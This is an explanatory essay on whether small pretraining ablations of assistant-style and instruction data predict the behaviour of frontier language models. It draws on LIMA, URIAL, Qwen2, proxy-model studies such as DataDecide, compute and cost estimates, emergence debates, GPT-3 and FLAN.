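# Do small pretraining experiments on assistant data tell us about frontier models?

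## What these experiments compare and why they use small models

Developers build an AI assistant such as ChatGPT in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across billions or trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model. In the second, post-training, they train the base model further on examples of good replies and on ratings of its answers, until it behaves as an assistant.

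A base model has had no post-training, so it may simply continue the text it is given. When asked a question, it often repeats the question or writes several more. Many base models do answer, though, particularly when the prompt starts with a few examples of requests and replies. Few-shot instruction following means carrying out a new request based on such examples, without any change to the model's weights.

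That ability may come from ordinary human text. The web is full of forum answers, recipes and exam questions with solutions, and a model that predicts this text well enough might learn the pattern of request and reply. Or the ability may come from assistant-style data, meaning text in which a helpful reply follows a request, which either the developer added to the corpus or a web crawler collected from the output of earlier chatbots. The source matters to anyone who uses a base model to show what can be learned from human writing alone.

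### The evidence from 2023

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the best-known early answer, the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pretraining, and later training only teaches it which format to use with people. To test this, the researchers took LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and trained it further on just 1,000 prompts with careful replies, about 750,000 tokens in all. Human judges rated the resulting model, also called LIMA, as equal to or better than GPT-4 in 43% of comparisons, and equal to or better than DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in 65%.

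Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, did away with the further training. Their method, URIAL, places a system prompt and three fixed worked examples in front of every request. On a test set of 1,000 instructions, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat the official assistant versions of Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b. They also had the chat version of a smaller Llama-2 write answers and checked, token by token, what its base version would have put next. The base model's first choice agreed 77.7% of the time, and most of the large disagreements concerned words of manner such as "However" and "Thank". (At each position the base model had the chat model's answer so far in front of it, so some of this agreement comes from the assistant's own opening words.)

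Later work has questioned how much this establishes. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies show only that superficial methods achieve some of alignment's effects. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never precisely defined, and that supporters of the hypothesis have offered quite different kinds of evidence.

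Both experiments compare pretraining with what comes after it, but neither examines what the pretraining data contained, which makes it hard to tell where instruction following comes from. Zhou and colleagues describe pretraining as learning from raw text. Lin and colleagues define a base model as one without any *subsequent* training on instruction data, which leaves open what the corpus contained. If it contained assistant-style data, the success of 1,000 examples, or of three, may only show that a small number of examples can bring back something the model had already learned. The hypothesis would still be true as worded, but the reason would be that some of the assistant training had moved into pretraining.

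Even very slight contamination with assistant-style data could matter. LIMA's whole training set would make up about one ten-millionth of a 7-trillion-token corpus. If one millionth of that corpus were assistant-style data, the corpus would contain more than nine times as much of it as LIMA's training set. Scattered documents probably teach less per token than LIMA's examples, which were repeated five to ten times at the very end of training, but experiments would have to measure how much less.

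### Qwen2, a base model with instruction data inside

Neither 2023 experiment measured how much assistant-style data its base models were pretrained on. The pretraining data for Qwen2, a family of models from Alibaba, is known to have included some. In *Qwen2 Technical Report*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) write that they integrated "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into pretraining, as they had with earlier Qwen models, but they don't give the amount. Their aim was to improve in-context learning and instruction following, which is the ability at issue here. They also used existing Qwen models to filter the corpus and to write some of it. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the next generation relied more on the assistant versions of Qwen2, which were used to score pretraining samples, sort them by domain and generate synthetic text on mathematics, code and general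 knowledge.

The Qwen team still releases the product of this pretraining as a base model, and by the usual definition it is one. But if Qwen2-72B does a task correctly after being given three worked examples, that doesn't show what a model can learn from human text alone. It doesn't show that the instruction data helped either, because a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on 7 trillion tokens, might have done the same without it. To find out, we would need to compare it with a second Qwen2 trained without the instruction data, which Alibaba has not released.

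### Three ingredients

Discussions of "contaminated" base models tend to run together three kinds of text.

**Instruction data** consists of curated request-and-response pairs that a developer adds deliberately, as Alibaba did. The developer knows how much of it there is and can leave it out.

**Chatbot transcripts** are conversations with existing assistants, or articles generated by them, that people posted online and web crawlers collected into a corpus. The people who build the corpus don't choose how many it contains and can't be sure they have removed them all.

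**Text that merely discusses AI** includes news stories about ChatGPT, research papers on language models and novels with a helpful computer in them. Such text teaches only by description. A model can learn from it that assistants exist and tend to be polite, but the text need not contain any requests with replies, so it is not assistant-style data.

The distinction matters when cleaning a corpus. Suppose a researcher deletes every page containing the phrase "as an AI language model". This will remove some transcripts and some journalism about chatbots, but almost no instruction data, because a worked answer about photosynthesis, for example, is unlikely to mention AI. If the model's behaviour then changes, the researcher cannot tell which kind of data was responsible.

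Some text is hard to classify. Synthetic textbook pages, such as those Qwen's assistant models wrote, may have an assistant's manner but contain no request. Answers that people write on forums are also hard to place, because they respond to requests and can read like an assistant's. Zhou and colleagues took 600 of their 1,000 training examples from Stack Exchange and the how-to site wikiHow because good answers there already resemble those of a helpful AI. An experimenter should still count such answers as ordinary human text and leave them in, since the open question is whether that kind of text is enough.

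### An ablation step by step

An ablation is an experiment that removes or adds one ingredient and holds the rest fixed. For instruction data it goes roughly as follows.

1. The researchers assemble a corpus without assistant-style data, either by filtering or by using only web pages from before chatbots became common.
2. They make a second version in which instruction data replaces some of the ordinary text, say 1% of the tokens. Replacing text, as opposed to adding it, keeps the two versions the same length.
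3. They train one model from scratch on each version, with the same architecture, parameter count and training schedule. The model without assistant-style data is the clean arm, and the model with it is the contaminated arm.
4. They give both models the same prompts, each with a few worked examples and then a new request, and score the replies.
5. They compare the scores, ideally after repeating the whole procedure with different random seeds, since two training runs on identical data also differ a little.

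Researchers can also limit the comparison to the decay phase, the last part of pretraining, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) falls and developers often add their curated or instruction data. They train a single model up to that point, copy it, and finish training the two copies on different data. This saves nearly half the compute, but it only tests assistant-style data that arrives late and provides little evidence about transcripts scattered through the whole corpus.

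If the clean arm follows instructions well and the contaminated arm does no better, then ordinary text is enough, at least for models of that size. If the contaminated arm is clearly ahead, the added data made a difference, again at that size. Both conclusions require scores between the test's floor, the lowest score it can register (25% for guessing among four options), and its ceiling, the highest. When both arms score at the floor, the difference between them is zero, and we learn nothing from it about the data.

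Small models are at particular risk of this. Many abilities seem to have a threshold of pretraining compute below which a model scores no better than chance. If few-shot instruction following has such a threshold and the experiment uses less compute than that, the clean arm will fail regardless of what human text could have taught a larger model. The contaminated arm may fail too, but it could succeed if assistant-style data lowers the threshold.

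### The distance to frontier scale

Pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a pretraining run uses. For the standard kind of language model a simple approximation serves:

C = 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, which gives the factor of 6.

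Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a typical size for an academic ablation, therefore takes 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations (6e20 FLOP). A much longer run, with 1.9 billion parameters and 2.8 trillion tokens, takes about 3.2e22 FLOP. For Qwen2-72B the formula gives 3.0e24 FLOP, which agrees with the figure in the public database of training compute kept by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute.

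The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of used about 5e26 FLOP to train Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. That is about 830,000 times the compute of the 1-billion-parameter model and 16,000 times that of the longer run.

The 5e26 figure covers all of training, and pretraining alone may have used much less. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Still, Epoch AI puts Grok 3, with its far smaller share of reinforcement learning, at 4.6e26, and even halving the figure would leave the small experiments four to six orders of magnitude below it.

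The true distance is probably larger now. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but there is no known published estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026. Developers often don't disclose the number, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recently reported pretraining losses for its models, which measure how badly each model predicts unseen text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Better data and algorithms also lower the loss, so we can't work out the compute from the loss alone, but it would be surprising if Grok 4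 were still at the frontier.

### What a larger comparison would cost

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, but warns that these numbers are based on vague public statements. Dividing the cost by the run's 5e26 FLOP gives about one dollar per 1e18 FLOP. The table uses that rate to estimate the cost of the other runs. An ablation usually involves more than two models, so the last column gives the cost of a modest design with twelve models, using three random seeds for a clean mixture and for each of three doses of instruction data.

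| Run | Compute (FLOP) | One model | Twelve models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B parameters, 100B tokens | 6e20 | $600 | $7,000 |
| 1.9B parameters, 2.8T tokens | 3.2e22 | $31,000 | $380,000 |
| Qwen2-72B, 7T tokens | 3.0e24 | $3 million | $36 million |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | $490 million | $5.9 billion |

These figures are rough, and probably too low for the small runs, because a university group rarely gets as much computation out of each chip as xAI does. They also leave out salaries and failed attempts. But these errors would have to be enormous to change the conclusion. A university group can afford the first row and, with a good grant, the second. Only companies can afford the rest, and a company that trained a clean arm at frontier scale would spend several hundred million dollars on a model it expects to be worse than its product.

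So companies also experiment on small models. Yang and colleagues chose the mixture of sources for Qwen2 by running experiments on scaled-down versions. Zhou and colleagues tested the effects of data quality and diversity on a model with 7 billion parameters, while their main model had 65 billion. A small model used to predict how a choice of data will affect a large one is called a proxy model. Developers rely on proxy models when planning very expensive training runs, which is at least some reason to think that small experiments can be informative.

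## The view that small experiments predict large models

A small proxy model can guide the choice of pretraining data, even if it scores far below a large model, as long as the corpus that gives the better small model also gives the better large one. For assistant-style data, this view implies that if the contaminated arm beats the clean arm at 1 billion parameters, it will also win at frontier scale. Several research groups have tested the general claim by training models of different sizes on the same corpora and comparing the rankings.

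### Agreement across sizes

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of between 40 million and 760 million parameters on each of ten training sets. Six of the sets each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and automatic selection methods produced the other four. The researchers measured each model's loss on six test sets, including ordinary web text, questions about a given passage (SQuAD) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). For each test set, they calculated how closely the ten losses at a smaller size correlated with the ten at 760 million parameters.

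Small and large models generally responded to changes in training data in closely correlated ways. Models with 57 million parameters responded much like the 760-million-parameter models, despite using 175 times less compute. With the smallest models, which used 370 times less compute, the correlation was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA but stayed high on the other four test sets. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that proxies this small tend to predict poorly, which seems rather harsh given the results on those four.

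The factor of 370 refers to compute. In parameters, the smallest models were only 19 times smaller. Every model was trained on tokens in proportion to its parameters, so compute grew with the square of the parameter count, and 19 squared is 361. Reading 370 as a ratio of parameters would greatly overstate how far the method reaches, because a model with 370 times the parameters would need about 137,000 times the compute at the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

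Some of their proxies did no better than guessing on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and on COPA, a test of cause and effect. The proxies' losses still correlated strongly with those of the large models. So in an experiment below a threshold, two arms can both score no better than chance while the difference in their losses carries information about the data.

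The proxies did less well when the researchers used them to select data, which is what developers want them for. Training data selected with any of the proxies, even the smallest at 125 million parameters, was better for the 760-million-parameter model than a random selection. But the benefit began to shrink when the proxy's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's, a much smaller gap than 175-fold.

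Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, tested whether rankings of data from small models hold for a much larger one. They prepared web data in ten ways, trained models of three sizes on each version, and scored them on 22 tests. The scores of models with about 400 million parameters correlated at 0.885 with those of models with 7 billion, which took 285 times as much compute to train. For models with 1.4 billion parameters, the correlation with the largest models was 0.919. These correlations are imprecise because they rest on only ten methods, but they are hard to explain if what counts as good data changes with model size.

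Much smaller proxies can work when the choice is how to mix a fixed set of sources. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) fits a statistical model to results from 512 mixtures, each tested on a network with 1 million parameters, and uses it to predict how 64 other mixtures would rank at 1 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual orders was 0.975, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. A standard machine-learning method fitted to the same small runs had a correlation of 0.962.

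### Choosing between two corpora

Results from small and large models can correlate highly across many corpora even when the small experiments misrank corpora of similar quality. An ablation compares just two corpora, so the share of pairs that small experiments rank correctly is a more relevant measure than correlation.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models to test how often small experiments identify the better pretraining corpus for a larger model. The models covered 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds for each combination, though they stopped most repeat runs below 1 billion early to save compute. For each of the 300 pairs of corpora, they checked whether the corpus that did better at a small size also did better at 1 billion parameters, judging by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. With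 roughly one fiftieth of the compute, results at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better corpus for about 80% of pairs, against 50% by chance, which leaves about 60 pairs in the wrong order.

The wrong predictions are probably concentrated among pairs of corpora of nearly equal quality. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between runs on the same corpus could reach 2 percentage points, which can easily hide a smaller real difference. This is a problem for ablations of assistant-style data, where the two corpora may share 99% of their text. One of the 300 pairs is such an ablation, because the suite includes the corpus Dolma 1.7 both with and without Flan, a collection of instruction data. But an average over 300 pairs doesn't show how reliable the small models were on that one.

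Reliability also varied by test. For an easy set of school science questions, small models predicted the ranking with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. On HellaSwag and two other tests, their predictions were useless until compute passed a certain level, and then improved steadily. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it took at least partly trained 1-billion-parameter models to make better than trivial predictions.

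Part of this problem comes from the scoring. Accuracy measures only whether the correct answer got the highest probability, so a model that raises that probability from 5% to 20% may be no more accurate. When Magnusson and colleagues scored the small models by the probability itself, they could predict more than 80% of the pairwise choices on several tests using 0.01% of the target's compute, about what their 10-million-parameter model used. These tests included MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and two programming tests on which the small models' accuracy had been useless for prediction. Two mathematics tests became predictable only when the researchers scored the large models by probability as well, which shows which corpus makes correct solutions more likely rather than which produces the better problem solver.

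Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, using the same 25 corpora. They ran small models on expert-written solutions and recorded at each token how highly the model ranked the expert's choice and how uncertain it was. With models of 4 to 90 million parameters, they ranked the corpora for the 1-billion-parameter target as well as direct testing did, using about 10,000 times less compute.

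The same work shows that a model's loss on general web text can be a poor guide to what the model can do. Across 18 reasoning models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, that loss had a rank correlation of 0.36 with performance on difficult reasoning tests, while a combination of the new measures reached 0.81. The models differed in architecture and post-training as well as data, so this result doesn't contradict Khaddaj and colleagues.

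### The learning rate

Most of these experiments used the same training settings for every corpus at a given size, but a company training a large model will tune the settings to its chosen corpus. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked whether small models can predict how corpora rank after such tuning. They compared 23 corpora and tuned each larger model, of up to 1 billion parameters, separately for each corpus. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

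With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the small and the tuned larger models was below 0.75. When the researchers trained the small models with much lower rates, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three types of proxy they tried. They recommend rates of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, one or two orders of magnitude below normal.

The ranking of datasets could change even when model size stayed the same. In one comparison, a model with 125 million parameters did better when trained on a well-known web corpus than on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. With a slightly higher learning rate, it did better on the stricter version, both in loss and in its average score across five tests.

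Wang and colleagues explain this with an approximation for a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the loss on validation text changes by about

−ηa + (η²/2)b

Here a measures how well the update from the training data aligns with the direction that would improve the validation loss, and b measures how sharply the loss curves along that update. Suppose corpus A has a = 1.0 and b = 8, while corpus B has a = 0.9 and b = 4 (invented numbers). At η = 0.01, A looks better because it lowers the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0088. At η = 0.1, the curvature matters more, and A lowers the loss by 0.06 and B by 0.07. At a very low learning rate, the second term nearly vanishes, so the comparison depends almost entirely on a. Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified kind of neural network, that training wide enough networks at a low enough rate ranks two datasets in the same order as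 an infinitely wide network would.

This result supports the view but weakens some of the evidence for it. Small models can predict well, but the usual way of training them may not be the right one, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the findings of *DataDecide* may partly depend on its fixed training settings. Li and colleagues, however, report experiments in which improvements to the data were largely independent of the training settings. The disagreement matters for close comparisons, where a small interaction between data and settings can change which dataset performs better.

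The low-rate method has another problem when applied to assistant-style data, because at low rates the ranking mostly reflects how similar the training text is to the validation text. If the validation text consists of helpful replies to requests, the contaminated arm will win almost automatically, since it has trained on similar text. We would learn very little from that win about whether a large clean model can follow instructions.

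### All-or-nothing scoring and sudden abilities

Many researchers have described emergent abilities, meaning abilities that are absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. If they are right, no measurement on a small model could reveal how training data affects such an ability. In the main theoretical reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that the models improve gradually and that the abruptness comes from how they are scored.

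Schaeffer and colleagues start from the probability p that a model gets one token of an answer right. If an answer has L tokens and counts only when all of them are correct, the chance of success is roughly p to the power L. This treats errors on different tokens as independent, which they admit is not true. Because L is an exponent, as p rises steadily, the chance of success stays near zero for a long stretch and then climbs steeply.

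In a hypothetical example, an answer is 20 tokens long, and the loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in parameters. The probability p of each token is e^(−loss).

| Parameters | Loss per answer token | p | Exact match (p²⁰) | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.00001% | 11.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.03% | 6.6 |
| 10 billion | 0.20 | 0.82 | 1.8% | 3.6 |
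| 100 billion | 0.10 | 0.90 | 13.5% | 1.9 |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 0.95 | 36.8% | 1.0 |

The last column shows that the models improve with size across the whole range. But a researcher who counts exact matches on a 500-question test would expect no correct answers from the two smallest models and about 9, 68 and 184 from the next three, so the ability would seem to appear at around 10 billion parameters.

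Suppose that assistant-style data lowers the loss of the 1-billion-parameter model from 0.40 to 0.30. Exact match rises from 0.03% to 0.25%. In a test of 500 answers, that means going from none correct to perhaps one, which is too small a change to count as evidence. The expected number of wrong tokens per answer falls from 6.6 to 5.2, and the same 500 answers would show that difference clearly. A small experiment may therefore find no effect because it used the wrong score.

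Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When scored by exact match, they seemed to improve suddenly with size on answers of four or five digits. When the researchers instead counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. They also added enough test problems to measure very low success rates, and found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

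They then examined the abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of these labels depended on one of two scores, exact match or whether the model chose the right option in a multiple-choice question. When they replaced the multiple-choice score for Google's LaMDA family of models with one based on the probabilities given to the options, the sudden jumps disappeared.

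*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes that sudden jumps in ability "evaporate" in the published figures when scores are continuous, and questions the formula used to decide which BIG-Bench results count as emergent. For four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the formula gives 8.5, which is too low to count, although most people would call the last step a jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) finds that a threshold on MMLU remains even with continuous scores.

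The alternative scores also depend on having a known answer. Two four-digit numbers have only one correct sum, so it is easy to count the wrong digits. A request for a polite note declining an invitation has thousands of good replies, and a model might write an excellent one that shares few tokens with the reference. For open-ended instructions, a researcher can measure the probability a model assigns to one good reply, but that is only indirectly related to whether the model would write a good reply itself.

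Even if every ability improves smoothly with size, the order of two corpora can change. Suppose the clean arm follows the losses in the table, while the contaminated arm starts with a lower loss, 0.60 at 100 million parameters, that falls by only 40% with each tenfold increase in size. At 1 billion parameters the contaminated arm still has the lower loss, 0.36 against 0.40, but at 10 billion it has the higher one, 0.22 against 0.20. Both curves are smooth, yet someone who had tested only the two smallest sizes would have chosen the wrong corpus for the largest. The argument about scoring gives a reason to expect a signal in small models, but experiments are needed to show whether that signal correctly predicts which corpus is better for large ones.

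### Cases where the order changes

Magnusson and colleagues often saw the curves for different corpora cross, although they found it hard to tell true crossings from noise. They tried eight ways of extrapolating from models trained at several small sizes, which might in principle predict a crossing. For the same compute, none led to better choices than simply ranking the corpora at one size.

A recent example is *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), which compares models trained on a limited set of Wikipedia-derived text repeated different numbers of times. At 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24. At 80 million, little more than double the size, 24 repetitions were better by 0.139 nats (the unit of loss in the table above). A likely reason is that larger models memorise repeated text more easily. Developers may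 well repeat a small curated set of instruction data when they add it to a huge corpus, and relying on a proxy model could lead them to repeat it too often.

*AutoData* (2026) uses language models to search for rules for selecting pretraining text and a small proxy model to evaluate the results. The selected data gave lower loss than the alternatives in models with 8 to 20 layers. At 24 layers, it gave about the same loss as the unselected corpus but still beat the alternatives on a set of benchmark tasks.

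The closest comparison in subject matter comes from fine-tuning, where the data already consists of instructions and replies. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests seven ways of selecting such data, found using a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a model with 7 billion. The rank correlation was 0.82, though the best two selections swapped places and the third-best fell to fifth. Of the 21 pairs, 17 (81%) kept their order, which is similar to the success rate in *DataDecide*, but seven selections are too few to make much of the similarity.

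### How far the evidence reaches

The "large" models in these experiments are small compared with frontier models. The table compares their compute with the estimated 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4. The figures for Khaddaj and colleagues and for Wang and colleagues are based on an assumed 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Experiment | Proxy and target (parameters) | Gap in compute | Target's compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 relative to target |
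|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaddaj and colleagues | 57M and 760M | 175× | 7e19 | 7,000,000× |
| Wang and colleagues | 125M and 1B | 60× | 1.2e20 | 4,000,000× |
| Magnusson and colleagues | 150M and 1B | 50× | 7e20 | 700,000× |
| Li and colleagues | 400M and 7B | 285× | 5.7e21 | 88,000× |

If the agreement that Li and colleagues found held for another step of the same size beyond their 7-billion-parameter models, it would extend to about 1.6e24 FLOP, roughly half the compute of Qwen2-72B and still some 300 times less than that of Grok 4. This assumption has some support, since the correlations have held over several ranges of compute, but the step spans the range where few-shot instruction following may first appear.

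The choice of tests makes it harder to judge how well small experiments predict large models. Magnusson and colleagues picked multiple-choice tests because these suit models of up to 1 billion parameters, and they say a larger target would call for different tests. Li and colleagues built their main score from 22 tasks that give a steady signal even in small models. Both choices are sensible for comparing corpora, but they leave out abilities that only large models have, so we can't infer from good agreement on these tests whether small-model results would also predict those abilities.

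None of these pretraining experiments measured open-ended instruction following. The multiple-choice tests only compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, so the model never has to write anything. A base model that responded to every request with more questions could score well and still be useless as an assistant.

Khaddaj and colleagues found their weakest correlations on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which consist of questions with short answers. This may be relevant to assistant data because, of their six test sets, these two come closest to a request followed by a reply. However, two test sets are limited evidence, and TriviaQA also depends heavily on factual knowledge, which small models have less room to store.

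We also can't safely use loss as a substitute for ability here. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that pretraining loss tracks capability across changes in size, architecture and training settings, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. But an ablation deliberately changes the data, so the clean and contaminated arms may have the same loss on web text and still differ in how well they follow instructions.

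Even a perfect ranking would only tell us whether assistant-style data helps. To learn whether ordinary human text is enough, we need to predict how well the clean arm would perform at a large size, and such predictions have a poorer record than rankings. In *DataDecide*, the standard method predicted the scores of the 1-billion-parameter models with an average error of 3.1 percentage points, but it had data from models that used almost half as much compute. The worst variant was off by 65 points. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) lists 28 tasks on which performance got worse, fluctuated, stayed flat or suddenly jumped as models improved. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably in that work.

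## The view that following instructions from examples requires scale

The second view is that a model can learn few-shot instruction following from ordinary human text, but only with far more pretraining compute than a typical ablation uses. If so, experiments on small models can rank corpora well and still provide no evidence about this ability, because none of the models has it.

Testing this view requires models of different sizes that cannot have learned from chatbots. Developers trained some large models of this kind before ChatGPT existed. More recently, a few groups have trained models only on old books and newspapers.

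### Why models from before ChatGPT are still useful

Text collected before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 can't contain its replies or those of later assistants. Older chatbots existed, but few could carry out open-ended requests, and developers did not yet commonly add instruction data to pretraining. A large model from 2020 is therefore close to a clean arm, meaning one pretrained without assistant data, even though nobody filtered its data for this purpose. Such models are weak by 2026 standards, but that matters little for finding out where an ability comes from.

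The base model behind LIMA belongs in this group. Meta took the web pages for LLaMA from crawls made between 2017 and 2020, so the 1,000 examples that Zhou and colleagues used can hardly have brought out habits learned from ChatGPT. Meta also says that the pretraining text for Llama-2, which Lin and colleagues prompted with three examples, ends in September 2022. Mistral-7b's developer has not described its pretraining data, so we can't say the same of that model. The LLaMA and Llama-2 results are some evidence that pretraining on human text is enough for a model to follow instructions from examples at 65 or 70 billion parameters, but they don't show whether it is enough at 1 billion.

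### How much examples helped GPT-3

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. Each processed 300 billion tokens during training, so the largest took about 3.2e23 FLOP. They tested the models with three kinds of prompt, without changing the weights. A zero-shot prompt contained only a description of the task, a one-shot prompt added one worked example, and a few-shot prompt contained as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100.

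On TriviaQA, the largest model answered 64.3% of the questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. On CoQA, a series of conversational questions about a passage, its score rose from 81.5 to 84.0 and then 85.0 out of 100. GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from the year before, had scored 55.

Average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size when the prompt had no examples, and rose faster when it included them. Extra examples also helped large models much more than small ones on a simple task, removing random symbols from a word. The researchers suggest that larger models are perhaps better at learning from a prompt. Part of the widening gap may come from the scoring, as Schaeffer and colleagues' argument implies. The examples multiplied the odds of a correct TriviaQA answer by about 1.37, and the same multiplier would raise a model's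 accuracy from 5% to less than 7%.

On most tasks, scores rose fairly smoothly with model size, so these results don't show a threshold. Even the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored poorly on ANLI, a test of judging whether one statement follows from another, and on the reading tests RACE and QuAC.

GPT-3's examples also demonstrated something different from what an assistant has to do. A few-shot prompt for translation contains translations, followed by another sentence to translate. The three fixed examples in URIAL are usually unrelated to the new request, so the model has to pick up the general pattern of a request followed by a helpful reply. Brown and colleagues mostly measured whether GPT-3 could repeat the task shown in its examples. They also leave open whether it learns that task from the examples or recognises one it saw during pretraining. If it mainly recognises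 tasks, how often the pattern appeared in the corpus could matter as much as the size of the model.

### Base models in the role of an assistant

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Anthropic, 2021) comes closer to the second skill. The researchers gave base models of up to 52 billion parameters a long prompt before each conversation. The prompt consisted of invented dialogues in which an assistant gives helpful, honest and harmless replies, and the model continued in the same role.

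Because such a prompt takes up space and computing time, they also tried to build its effect into the weights, a method they call context distillation. If p₀ is the original model, C the prompt and X ordinary text, they trained a new model p_θ to minimise

L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

This quantity is zero when the new model makes the same predictions without the prompt as the original makes with it. People who chatted with the models seem to have found the distilled versions slightly worse than the prompted ones. Both versions lost a little accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage.

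These models got their assistant's manner from a prompt and from text collected before ChatGPT, which is good evidence that human text can be enough to produce it. It is weaker evidence about how large a model has to be to follow instructions, because adopting an assistant's tone is easier than doing what someone asks. A small model might adopt the tone and still get most requests wrong.

### Instruction data that helped only large models

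*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, a 2021 Google paper by Wei, Bosma and colleagues, compares model sizes more directly. The researchers started with LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter base model, and trained it further on instructions. They rewrote 62 existing datasets as requests in plain English, with ten wordings for each dataset, and sorted them into twelve types of task. To test each type, they used a version of the model tuned without any datasets of that type. The tuned model, FLAN, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt.

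LaMDA-PT is informative about what a large model had learned from human text by 2021. Its corpus contained web documents, Wikipedia and dialogues, none of which could have come from ChatGPT. Wei and colleagues considered the base model unsuitable for plain instructions, so they tested it with GPT-3's prompts instead. It did much better with examples in the prompt, and FLAN without examples generally did roughly as well as or better than LaMDA-PT with them. So at this size, examples in the prompt and instruction data in training could partly substitute for each other.

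The researchers repeated the tuning on models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. They left three types of task out of the tuning: answering factual questions, reasoning with common sense, and judging whether one statement follows from another. Tuning substantially improved the two largest models' performance on these tasks but made the three smaller models worse at them.

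Instruction data made the model worse at new tasks at 8 billion parameters but better at 68 billion. An experiment that stopped at the smaller size would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the larger model. This reversal is the best single piece of evidence for the second view.

Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 tasks may use up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how instructions work in general. Their recipe may have made the problem worse, because they tuned on instruction data alone for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens. Mixing the same data into a pretraining corpus, at 1% of the tokens, might not crowd out anything. So the result doesn't show that pretraining experiments require a minimum model size somewhere between 8 and 68 billion parameters.

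In the same work, FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven tasks that involve finishing a sentence or working out what a pronoun refers to. Wei and colleagues reason that an instruction adds nothing when the task already looks like ordinary text prediction. HellaSwag and COPA are tasks of this kind, so a clean and a contaminated arm could easily score the same on them at any model size.

### Does the ability emerge or only grow?

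The usual definition of emergence comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei, who led the work on FLAN, and others. Under this definition, an ability is emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extending the curve for smaller models. FLAN's gain on unseen tasks fits, because nobody could have predicted the result at 68 billion parameters from the scores of the three smaller models.

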